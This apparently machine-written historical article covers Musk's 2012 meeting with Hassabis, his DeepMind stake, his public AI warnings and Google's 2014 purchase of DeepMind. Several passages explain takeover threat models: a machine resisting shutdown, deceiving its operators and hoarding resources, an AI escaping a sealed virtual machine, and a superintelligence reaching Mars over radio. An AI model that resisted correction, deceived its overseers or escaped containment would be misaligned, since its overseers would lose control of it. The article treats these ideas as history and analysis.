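# Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind and his warnings about AI

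## The 2012 meeting at SpaceX and the conversation about Mars

In 2012 Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, met Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former video game designer who had co-founded DeepMind, a small artificial intelligence company in London. Over lunch at the SpaceX factory they talked about Musk's plan to settle Mars and the possibility that intelligent machines might wipe out humanity. Musk soon bought a small stake in DeepMind. Over the next three years he warned the public about AI, tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and helped found a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Several writers have described the lunch, and they disagree about which man brought up the danger.

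### DeepMind before the meeting

Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had written his doctorate on the theory of machine intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded a telephone helpline and a conflict-resolution consultancy. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. This was a slightly embarrassing goal at the time. Legg told Olson (2025), in *Supremacy*, a history of DeepMind and OpenAI, that the three used to meet in an Italian chain restaurant near University College London so that nobody would overhear them. Legg predicted in 2010 that AGI would take two decades, as Hassabis recalled in a podcast interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

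Legg also thought that success might kill everyone. He worried about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a blogger's summary of a recent Hassabis biography, Legg argued in his 2008 thesis that a competent enough machine pursuing almost any goal would resist being switched off, deceive operators who tried to constrain it, and gather far more resources than the task needed. The machine needs no malice to do these things, because they help with nearly every goal. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later popularised the point with the example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which uses up the Earth, including its people, as raw material. A danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, as this one could, is called an existential risk. In 2011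 Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century".

Such a company was hard to fund. British investors offered too little money to hire good people, so the founders sought out Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder whose venture capital firm, Founders Fund, liked to back risky ideas. Hassabis got himself into a party at Thiel's house in 2010 and, having learned that Thiel loved chess, began by talking about the creative tension between the bishop and the knight. He told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, that he had prepared for the meeting for a year. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time), making Thiel DeepMind's first major investor.

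DeepMind's early backers had different worries about AI. By Olson's account, Thiel feared that powerful AI would arrive too late to rescue the world economy, while Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, feared the harm it might do. Tallinn had absorbed the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who thought machines were much more likely to destroy humanity than most people cared to admit. He invested partly to keep an eye on the company and to press it to hire safety researchers. Yudkowsky also played a part in Thiel's investment, since Metz and colleagues credit him with introducing Hassabis to Thiel. So by 2012, DeepMind's founders and investors routinely talked about human extinction.

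The company also needed more cash and would have greatly welcomed a second billionaire investor. According to a LessWrong review of the same biography, Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), by late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to put in more because he had decided that the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis spoke with Mallaby for more than thirty hours for the book.

### Musk's reasons for going to Mars

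Musk wanted a settlement on Mars so that people would survive there if something destroyed civilisation on Earth. He has named many possible threats over the years. In a television interview quoted in Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania*, he cited the gradual expansion of the sun, which will incinerate the Earth, though he said this was several hundred million years off. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, lists world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation in its account of the 2012 lunch. Metz and colleagues add overpopulation.

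A colony can serve as this kind of insurance only if it can survive without Earth, since a base that depends on shipments of food and spare parts would fail soon after they stopped. Musk accepts this requirement, which makes the project enormous. Becker writes in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* that Musk's stated aim is a self-sufficient settlement of a million people by 2050.

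### The conference, the factory and the canteen

Hassabis and Musk met at a private conference that Thiel's Founders Fund organised in California. The fund had invested in both SpaceX and DeepMind, which explains how Hassabis, a London researcher with no product, came to meet Musk. "Elon and I hit it off right away," Hassabis told Isaacson. Olson writes that Hassabis saw a chance to raise money and also badly wanted to see the rockets. He arranged a visit to SpaceX's headquarters in Los Angeles, toured the place, and sat down with Musk in the canteen, which overlooked the assembly lines and had rocket hulls hanging from the ceiling.

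In Isaacson's telling, Musk goes through his list of catastrophes and Hassabis tells him to add artificial intelligence, because machines could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to get rid of people. Musk says nothing for almost a minute, then concludes that Hassabis might be right. Nothing Hassabis says in this version counts against going to Mars, and the danger of AI gives Musk another reason to leave Earth.

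Metz and colleagues report a much more damaging objection from Hassabis, that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. They write that Musk was "speechless" because he had not considered that danger. Hassabis gave much the same account to The Guardian in 2025, in an interview reprinted as Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025). In that account, Musk described Mars as a backup planet. Hassabis asked what would happen if AI was the thing that went wrong, and said that an AI would easily get to Mars "through our communication systems or whatever it was". Hassabis recalled that Musk sat there for a minute and then, from the look on his face, seemed to think that this was probably true.

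Olson reverses the roles. In her version, Musk and Hassabis are arguing over whether a colony on another planet or advanced AI will matter more to history, and Musk raises the danger, saying people will need to be able to escape to Mars if AI gets out of control. Hassabis replies with a smile that the AI would reach them there too. Musk does not find it funny. Olson credits Musk's line to Vanity Fair, which published a long article by Maureen Dowd on Musk and AI in 2017. According to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over*, Dowd wrote in that article that one of Musk's reasons for settling other worlds was to have a "bolt-hole" from rogue AI.

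All four detailed accounts place Hassabis and Musk at the SpaceX factory, talking about Mars as a refuge and AI as a threat to human survival. In each, Musk takes the threat seriously and afterwards invests in DeepMind. The accounts leave open whether Hassabis gave Musk the idea that AI was dangerous, or whether Musk already believed it and Hassabis only persuaded him that Mars would not offer an escape.

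The three accounts in which Musk is caught off guard could easily all come from Hassabis's memory, so counting versions will not settle what happened. Only Musk and Hassabis were at the table. Hassabis is plainly the source for The Guardian's account, which appeared thirteen years after the meeting, and he is the only participant Isaacson quotes on it. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than eighty people, including Hassabis, but describe the lunch without naming a source. Dowd's article is older than all three, but by 2017 Musk had been warning about AI in public for years, and a line he was using then could have been added to the story of the 2012 meeting.

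Musk's minute of silence may have been a sign of astonishment or just a habit. In the same extract, Isaacson describes another long silence, in Austin in 2023, and reports that Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies, calls the habit "batch processing".

The evidence best fits the view that Musk knew of rogue AI before the lunch, as a familiar idea from films, but had not worked out what it meant for his own plans until Hassabis explained it. Hassabis said only "I don't think he'd thought much about AI at that point", which is a weaker claim than saying that Musk had never thought about it. Musk's lawyers later wrote, in a complaint against OpenAI that legalpdf reprinted in *Musk*, that he "has long been concerned" by the threat, but they did not say since when. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*, in a sardonic paraphrase of his case, puts him among a handful of visionaries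 who already understood the matter in 2012. The lawyers have a reason to date his fear early, since they argue that he founded OpenAI out of fear for humanity. Neither they nor any of the writers above produces a remark by Musk about AI from before the lunch.

Hassabis was a somewhat odd person to warn Musk about AI. Olson reports that he did not share the growing fear of superintelligent machines and expected AGI to solve humanity's largest problems. Metz and colleagues describe founders who took the risks seriously and believed that this made them the right people to build AGI. Either way, Hassabis had come to SpaceX partly to raise money. He had spent a year preparing a remark about chess for another billionaire, so he had probably thought about what to say to Musk. When he told Musk that AI could undo the Mars project, he was warning him, but he was also telling a potential investor that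 DeepMind was working on something more important than rockets.

### Whether Mars would help

Hassabis's objection can be tested without knowing who spoke first. Suppose some type of disaster has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth during a given period, and the same chance of killing everyone on Mars, and that the two events are independent. The chance of losing both planets is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the colony cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%.

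Now suppose that a disaster that begins on Earth always spreads to Mars. Humanity then dies out whenever Earth does, so the risk is back at 10% and the colony gives no protection. In the cases in between, the risk is 10% multiplied by the chance that the disaster spreads to Mars. If it spreads half the time, the risk is 5%.

Musk's catastrophes differ in how easily they could reach Mars. An asteroid would hit only one planet. A world war could spread to a colony with ties to the warring countries, but weapons sent from Earth would take several months to arrive. A superintelligence looks like the worst case, because software can travel as data, and a radio signal takes between three and twenty-two minutes to get from Earth to Mars.

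An AI would always follow people to Mars only if it had both the ability and a reason to go. Hassabis argued that it would have the ability, because if people can get to Mars, it would "obviously be easy" for an AI. That is convincing if the AI is better than people at nearly everything and still has working computers and transmitters after the disaster on Earth, but much less so if it breaks down along with the power stations it runs on.

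The colonists could also try cutting the radio link to Earth. Tallinn once suggested a similar precaution to Yudkowsky in a café near San Francisco airport, asking why a dangerous AI couldn't be built inside a virtual machine sealed off from every other computer. According to Olson, Yudkowsky answered that a virtual machine still runs on physical hardware, and a powerful enough AI would find a way to affect that hardware. Distance would isolate Mars far more than software isolates a virtual machine. But the city there would be full of computers, and the colonists would have to turn off the radio before anything harmful arrived, when Earth might still look normal.

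Legg's thesis helps explain why an AI would follow people to Mars. A machine that gathers resources and removes obstacles, whatever its goal, has reason to care about a million people with rockets, factories and the skill to build a rival superintelligence, even if it doesn't hate them. Other AI disasters would involve no such motive. People might use an AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone on Earth, but a pathogen, unlike an AI, can't be sent to Mars by radio. A machine with some narrow aim might wreck Earth as a side effect and have no use for another planet. Mars would protect people from these disasters about as well as it would from an asteroid hitting Earth. Hassabis was therefore right about the type of machine his company's founders had in mind, but he overstated his case about AI in general.

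Musk's plan also has a timing problem. In 2010, Legg forecast AGI for around 2030, while Musk's target for a self-sufficient city on Mars is 2050. If both came true, a dangerous AI would not need to follow anyone to Mars, because AGI would arrive about 20 years before a settlement there could survive without Earth.

Musk still saw Mars as a refuge in 2023, eleven years after Hassabis had pointed out the flaw in that idea. In Austin that year, he speculated to Isaacson about how much time was left to build a lasting colony before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. "Getting to Mars is now far more pressing," he said. He added that he also needed to make AI safe, and was starting an AI company to do so.

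## Musk's stake in DeepMind and his public warnings about AI

Soon after the lunch at SpaceX, Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work, according to Isaacson. The investment bought him about 3% of the company. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Musk received roughly $20 million for his shares and no longer had a stake in the company. His best-known warnings about AI all came after the sale.

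### What Musk bought

The Elon Musk Revocable Trust owned 505,051 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares at the time of the sale. *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a Business Insider article reprinted by Pulse Nigeria, takes these figures from a shareholder list that DeepMind filed with Companies House, the public register of companies. British companies had to file such a list every year at the time.

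| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at a price of $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $177.9 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136.1 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34.4 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29.2 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20.0 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |

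The last column uses the $650 million price that Metz and colleagues give. Dividing that by the number of shares gives $39.62 a share, which makes Musk's holding worth $20.0 million. Business Insider assumed a price of $600 million, which would make his shares worth $18.5 million.

The true sum was probably a little lower. Start-ups usually give staff options to buy shares cheaply, and a buyer has to pay for those too. If options added 10% to the number of shares, each share would fetch about $36 and Musk would get $18.2 million. The shares may also have carried different rights, since investors in young companies often get a class of share that pays out first. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* includes a notice from 19 December 2013, a month before the sale, that DeepMind had changed the rights attached to some of its shares. That could have raised or lowered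 the figure.

Isaacson's figure of $5 million matches the register. At $9.90 a share, $5 million buys 505,050.5 shares, which rounds up to exactly Musk's holding. Two round numbers would be unlikely to produce that match by accident, so Isaacson's figure is almost certainly correct. It means Musk roughly quadrupled his money, making a profit of about $15 million.

Press descriptions of the shareholders are less reliable than the share counts. When the sale became public, City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* described both Musk's trust and Founders Fund as small investors, which was true only of Musk's trust. The Business Insider article opens by saying Founders Fund owned more than all three founders. It owned more than any one of them, but less than the 5,039,683 shares (30.7%) they held together.

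The date of Musk's purchase is less certain. DeepMind issued new shares in several batches between late December 2011 and 12 March 2012, then none until 28 March 2013, with further batches in April, June and December of that year. If Musk bought new shares, he did so either by mid-March 2012 or more than a year later. The earlier purchase would have been possible only if he met Hassabis in the first weeks of 2012. Metz and colleagues put the meeting about two years after Hassabis won over Thiel in 2010, which suggests that they met in the second half of 2012 and that Musk bought his shares in spring 2013. The price also suggests the later date, since $9.90 a share values the company at up to $162 million, a lot for a start-up whose first major investor had put in £1.4 million.

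A 2013 purchase does not quite fit Isaacson's statement that Musk invested "promptly", although an investor can promise money months before a company issues the shares. Musk could also have bought existing shares from someone else, which would not appear as a new issue. DeepMind filed full lists of shareholders for September 2012 and September 2013, so comparing the two can settle the question.

### What a 3% stake gave him

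Musk's minority stake in DeepMind gave him a vote at shareholders' meetings, a copy of the annual accounts and a share of the proceeds if somebody bought the company. It gave him no say over research, which was up to the directors and the managers under them. He could not call a shareholders' meeting, because British company law requires 5% of the votes to do so. He also could not block a change to the company's constitution, which needs a 75% majority, though Founders Fund could.

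Musk also could not stop a sale without allies who held far more shares than he did. A bidder who wins over the holders of 90% of a British company's shares can generally force the rest to sell, and start-ups often agree to rules that let a smaller majority do the same.

Musk also had limited formal rights to information. DeepMind filed the abbreviated accounts that the law allows small companies, and even full accounts would have shown what it spent but not what its programs could do. He had to learn anything useful by talking to people. Hassabis had good reason to take his calls, since the company needed money and Musk might invest again. Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner on DeepMind's board, was a friend of Musk's.

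Jaan Tallinn, who had invested out of a similar worry, was in a much better position to monitor DeepMind. His fund ended up with only about 1% of the company, a third of Musk's stake, but Tallinn was a director, so he could ask what the company was working on, see its plans and vote on them. Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists him as a director from 23 December 2011, five days before DeepMind began issuing shares in its second round of funding, until 24 January 2014. It does not list Musk as a director.

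Even a seat on the board gave an investor limited power. A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that the founders had always held a board majority, but by number of directors this was true only some of the time. Hassabis was the only founder among three directors for most of 2011, and from June 2013 the founders held three of the six seats. Unless some directors' votes counted for more than others, the outsiders could have forced a tie in the final months, but they could not have outvoted the founders. Tallinn's directorship ended on the same day as everyone else's, when Google took over.

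### "Keep an eye on" AI

Musk gave his reason for investing in DeepMind in an interview with the business channel CNBC on 17 June 2014. The interviewers asked about Vicarious, a Californian AI company in which he had just invested. He replied that he had also been an investor in DeepMind, that he was not seeking a return in either case, and that he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence". *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the exchange at length.

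Vicarious had much the same ambition as DeepMind. According to BGR's *Elon Musk*, the company promised on its website to achieve human-level intelligence in vision, language and the control of movement, and its other backers included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

By the time of the interview, Google had owned DeepMind for five months and Musk had quadrupled his money, so he lost nothing by saying that he had never cared about the profit. He has been consistent, giving the same reason in an undated video with subtitles on Amara, *Artificial Intelligence is scary. Elon Musk explains why*, and again to Vanity Fair in 2017, as AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017) reported. But repeating the reason does not make it better supported, and nobody has produced a letter or email from the time of the purchase that states it.

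His habits as an investor are more persuasive evidence of his motive. Metz and colleagues report that he had an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, and that he broke it for DeepMind. He told CNBC that, apart from Vicarious, he invested in almost nothing but SpaceX, Tesla and SolarCity. He was SolarCity's chairman, but his cousins ran it, so he did not apply the rule strictly. An investor seeking an ordinary financial return had many easier options than a London laboratory with no product, and $5 million was a small sum for a billionaire. His profit is not evidence either way, because he would have made it whatever his motive.

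Musk's stated reason for investing, to guard against danger, is probably true but may be incomplete. Metz and colleagues write that he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology, which is a broader motive. It could include fear, curiosity and the wish not to miss something important, and Musk may well have felt all three.

The plan had an obvious flaw, which readers of the CNBC transcript quickly noticed. One commenter on LessWrong wondered how an investment would help anyone keep watch, and guessed that companies might tell their investors things they kept from others. Another objected more harshly that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research, so Musk was funding what he called dangerous, whatever his intentions. DeepMind had fewer than a hundred employees before the sale, and $5 million would have been a fairly large sum for a company that size. Musk could reply that others would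 have supplied the money, and that a worried shareholder was better than an indifferent one. That reply would be stronger if his shares had given him some power to change what DeepMind did.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

On CNBC, Musk was still vague about the danger. He mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity, and stressed that its builders had not expected this. When the interviewers asked which dangers anyone could do something about, he answered, "I don't know." One of them, Kelly Evans, suggested escaping to Mars. He replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly" (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*). Hassabis had raised this objection in the SpaceX canteen, and Musk now gave it as his own view.

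In August he used Twitter to recommend Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about how a superintelligence might escape human control, and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a more popular treatment of the same fear. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quotes a post in which Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

By October, Musk was also explaining why he feared AI. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) covered his warning that a program built to get rid of junk email might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people. Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates the same problem, which Musk calls "a bad utility function" in the Amara video. A utility function is the formula a machine uses to score possible outcomes. The machine does exactly what its formula rewards, but the people who wrote the formula have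 left out something they care about, such as their own survival. Musk adds that people control the planet because they are the most intelligent things on it, and would probably lose that control to anything smarter.

Later that month, speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that with AI "we're summoning the demon". The demon remark made headlines, including Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). He then compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, quotes a less colourful but more important remark, that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight,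 perhaps at both the national and the international level. Tallinn had helped to found CSER, and Musk had joined its advisory board a few months before.

In November 2014, a comment by Musk appeared briefly on Edge, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another's essays. He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast general AI was advancing, and that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most.

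Two months later he pledged $10 million, twice what he had put into DeepMind, to the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded, for research on keeping AI beneficial. In May 2015 he argued for regulation in a private meeting with President Obama. "Obama got it," he told Isaacson, but Musk also realised that the president would not act on it. This account does not include Obama's side.

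### What he learned from DeepMind and what he read

The Edge comment is the only one of these warnings in which Musk claimed to know something that outsiders did not. He could have learned through DeepMind how quickly its work was going. The company had built a system that taught itself to play Atari games such as *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, and an investor might have heard about it early. But DeepMind published the first Atari results in December 2013, so any specialist could read them by the time Musk was warning the public. He also stopped being a shareholder in January 2014. If he had more recent inside knowledge that November, it came from people he knew rather than from his stake.

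Musk's reasons for thinking AI dangerous owed more to books than to his 3% stake in DeepMind, which would not have taught him the arguments he later made. In June, before *Superintelligence* came out, he talked about films and could not name a danger that anyone might act on. By October he was talking about existential threats and regulation, and Bostrom's arguments are easy to recognise in what he said. Musk's point about intelligence and control is close to a comparison in the book's preface, which says that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Hassabis may have made Musk take the subject seriously, and Tallinn's circle of worried donors and academics probably helped.

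### The critics

Some of the people most worried about AI disliked the way Musk talked about it. Several commenters on LessWrong complained that the *Terminator* films teach people to fear a machine that hates them, so sensible people dismiss the real problem along with the story. One wrote that he had dismissed it himself until he read about the paperclip machine. Another defended the comparison, arguing that the computer in the films is never malicious. It attacks after people try to switch it off, much as Legg's thesis would predict. Musk's emphasis on what the builders "didn't expect" suggests that he had this better version in mind, but he didn't say so explicitly.

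The investor Roger McNamee objected that the world had more urgent problems, including mass surveillance and unwinnable wars. He told CNBC that worrying about AI was therefore irrelevant, and that people would probably have ruined the planet before AI worked. His argument depends on AI being far away.

AI researchers mostly thought Musk's warnings were exaggerated. Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress in one narrow area with the far harder job of building a machine with its own intentions. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mark Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to dinner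 that November with researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory, who tried and failed to change his mind. Metz (2018) first reported the dinner, in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, and found that neither man would discuss it in detail.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the best reply to Brooks, on Edge. He argued that a machine could cause trouble without consciousness or ill will if it were very good at making decisions and had a goal that didn't quite match what people want. This answers the objection about malevolence, but not the one about timing.

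Nobody in this argument predicted the timing especially well. Musk's ten-year window ended in November 2024 without the kind of AI catastrophe he had described, although "seriously dangerous" is vague enough to dispute. Brooks's estimate of a few hundred years looks far worse. AI has advanced so quickly since 2014 that McNamee's reason for ignoring it no longer holds either.

### Musk's view since then

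Musk still thinks AI could destroy humanity, but he now builds it himself and has a theory of how to make it safe. When he was starting his company xAI in 2023, he told Isaacson he wanted "a maximum truth-seeking AI". In his view, it would care about understanding the universe and would probably want to preserve humanity because people are an interesting part of it.

This argument is weak, and his own point about utility functions shows why. Curiosity is a goal like any other, and a machine could pursue it in ways that people would hate. Biologists find mice interesting, and they experiment on them and kill them. A curious superintelligence might keep a few thousand people for study, or just a detailed record of them, and use all other resources to build telescopes.

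Musk's objection to letting a large corporation control AI has also become harder to reconcile with his actions. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's biography, notes that he has merged his AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

Musk still calls for restraint. In September 2026 he backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development. Hassabis backed it too.

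## Google's purchase of DeepMind and Musk's attempt to prevent it

A few weeks after his lunch with Hassabis, Musk told Larry Page, Google's chief executive and a friend of more than a decade, about DeepMind. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, where, according to Isaacson, he brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively and Page dismissed them. About a year later, Musk tried to stop Page from buying DeepMind.

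### How Page found DeepMind

Musk may have helped Google find DeepMind. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the matter, write that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company by the end of 2012, soon after Musk's talk with Page. But Page would probably have heard of it anyway. Around that time Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor whose group had just built a program that recognised objects in photographs surprisingly well, auctioned his services and those of two students. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. By the time Google bought DeepMind, Hinton was on Google's staff and owned a few DeepMind shares.

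According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Page suggested at Musk's birthday party in Tarrytown, New York, in June 2013 that Hassabis join Google. Talks followed that autumn, along with a rival offer from Facebook, and in December Google's engineers inspected DeepMind's code. This is consistent with Metz and colleagues' account if Google and Facebook were interested in 2012 but made no offers until 2013. Olson writes instead that the approach began with an email inviting Hassabis to meet Page. Isaacson places Musk's 2013 birthday party in California's Napa Valley, but Metz and colleagues describe a Napa party in 2015, so Isaacson may have confused the two years.

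Page needed little persuading. According to Olson, Page told Hassabis he had thought of Google as an AI company since its earliest days in a friend's garage. When Page visited London, the founders showed him their Atari system playing *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They had trained it by reinforcement learning. The program tries moves, receives a numerical reward when it scores, and gradually comes to favour the moves that earn rewards. After about two hours it could aim the ball well enough to break through several layers of bricks. Legg told Page that the same method might teach a robot to find its way around a house.

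### The rival offers and the founders' conditions

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Hinton's auction made that promise hard to keep. Google had paid nearly $15 million each for Hinton and his students. At that rate, the $650 million it eventually paid for DeepMind would have bought about 44 researchers. Only a few dozen people in the world understood the kind of AI Hinton worked on, and Legg told Olson that many of them had joined DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers began getting unexpected calls from famous people offering to triple their pay. One former employee said that Mark Zuckerberg was among the callers, and that rivals would have torn the company apart if it had not sold.

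Zuckerberg also tried to buy DeepMind. The founders worried about what a corporation might do with AGI, and Suleyman, drawing on his work with non-profits, proposed an oversight board that would be responsible for safety and ethics instead of profit. Hassabis and Legg opposed the idea at first, but he persuaded them. Hassabis then told Zuckerberg that he would sell only if such a board had the legal right to control any superintelligence DeepMind built. Zuckerberg refused, and the talks collapsed.

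Facebook had offered more money than Google, though accounts differ on who would have received it. Metz and colleagues write that Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout. Olson describes a considerably higher price for the company, before any bonuses for founders who stayed on. The difference matters to the other shareholders, including Musk, because a bonus would have gone only to the founders. If Olson is right, the founders also gave up about $31 million themselves for every $100 million that Facebook offered above Google's price.

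They made two demands of Google: that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. London lawyers drafted an agreement setting out the board's role. Hassabis and Suleyman intended to choose the members themselves under this agreement. Google accepted after several months of tense negotiation. Olson writes that Page understood the board could make AGI harder to profit from, but agreed anyway.

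News of the sale broke on 26 January 2014. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) relayed a report by the technology site Re/code that the price was $400 million and that Page had led the deal himself. Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. Later accounts give $500 million, $600 million or $650 million. City A.M.'s headline gave £400 million, then about $660 million, so the $400 million figure may have come from confusing pounds with dollars. The $650 million that Metz and colleagues report is the most likely figure.

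### Musk's counter-offer

Isaacson writes that Musk was dismayed when he heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013. He and Luke Nosek, his friend on DeepMind's board, tried to raise the money to stop the purchase. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk argued that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry".

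What they offered is much less clear. Isaacson mentions financing, and Olson, citing a person familiar with the deal, says Musk offered to pay in Tesla shares, but neither gives an amount. According to Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023), the attempt never reached DeepMind's board. Nosek was a director and could have raised it there himself, so the plan probably never became a formal bid, with a price and proof that the buyers could pay it.

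Musk owned only 3% of DeepMind, but Nosek's involvement made the plan less hopeless. Nosek might have brought in his firm, Founders Fund, which together with Musk owned just over 30% of the company, almost exactly as much as the three founders. If both had refused to sell, Google could not have reached the 90% it would normally have needed to force the remaining shareholders to sell. But to match Google's price, Musk and the fund would have had to find roughly $450 million for the other shares, and then pay for the research. Nosek would also have had to persuade his partners to turn down the roughly $178 million that Founders Fund stood to receive from Google.

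Tesla shares were also a strange offer for a laboratory that needed cash. Earlier in 2013 Tesla had shut its factory and had about two weeks' worth of money left, according to CNN Money (2015), which was reporting on Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk. Musk responded by negotiating to sell Tesla to Google, and shook hands with Page on the talks. The company recovered and the sale never happened. DeepMind's founders would have been exchanging their shares for those of a carmaker that had almost failed that year, and the new shares would not have paid for computers until somebody sold them.

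Olson and Isaacson disagree about when Musk tried to buy DeepMind. In Olson's book, the founders turn down Facebook and then Musk ("They declined his offer too") before Google emails them. In Isaacson's, Musk is reacting to Google's plan to buy the company.

Musk seems more likely to have made a single attempt in late 2013, though he may have made two approaches, an early one in shares and a later one with Nosek. His remarks about Page make sense only if Page was already trying to buy DeepMind. An offer of Tesla shares would also have been very hard to take seriously in early 2013, when Musk was looking for someone to rescue Tesla. Olson's source may have remembered the events in the wrong order.

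### Why the founders chose Google

*Book review* describes Hassabis as unenthusiastic about Google but worn out by fundraising, and Olson adds that he was frustrated at having so little time for research. DeepMind had made fairly desperate attempts to earn its own income. It tried to build a fashion advice website, and its engineers had almost finished an iPhone game about astronauts racing to the Moon when Facebook made its offer.

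DeepMind's rich backers had not solved its funding problem. By late 2012, Thiel no longer wanted to invest more, and Musk, by Olson's account, was not a very active investor and only occasionally in touch with Hassabis. Suleyman later said that the billionaires "didn't really have our backs". This is a little harsh on investors who had put money into AGI when hardly anyone else would, but it explains why a promise from Musk and Nosek carried little weight. They were asking Hassabis to turn down Google, which had plenty of cash, and rely again on people whose support had been too small.

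Google could also give the researchers some of the world's most powerful computers, enormous amounts of data, and salaries that Facebook could not easily beat. The system that learned *Breakout* had to play the game hundreds of times, and more ambitious projects would need far more computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Mallaby, argues that Hassabis understood that whoever could keep funding the work would win the race. It also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling for the kind of funding he secured in 2014.

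Olson writes that DeepMind's founders valued Musk's money and connections but did not trust him enough to put him in charge of AGI. He was known as a capricious boss who fired people for no clear reason and had pushed out one of Tesla's co-founders. Page had accepted the founders' conditions in writing, and neither Isaacson nor Olson mentions Musk offering them anything similar.

Musk and Page stayed on good terms for a while. In 2014, Page told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

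### The oversight board meets at SpaceX

After Google bought DeepMind, Musk still had one way to influence it, because Page had agreed to make him a member of the oversight board. According to Metz and colleagues, the board first met at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Musk concluded that the board was, in Isaacson's paraphrase, "basically bullshit", and it never met again.

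Isaacson does not give Musk's reasons, but some are easy to guess. The founders had asked for an independent board of technologists and ethicists. Of the five people Isaacson places at the meeting, counting Musk, three worked for Google or DeepMind, and none was an ethicist. The board's main power was over AGI, which nobody had built, so it had nothing to control in 2015. Musk could listen and object, much as he could when he owned shares. If Google ignored the board, the founders could go to court or resign, but they could no longer threaten to sell to someone else because Google owned the whole company.

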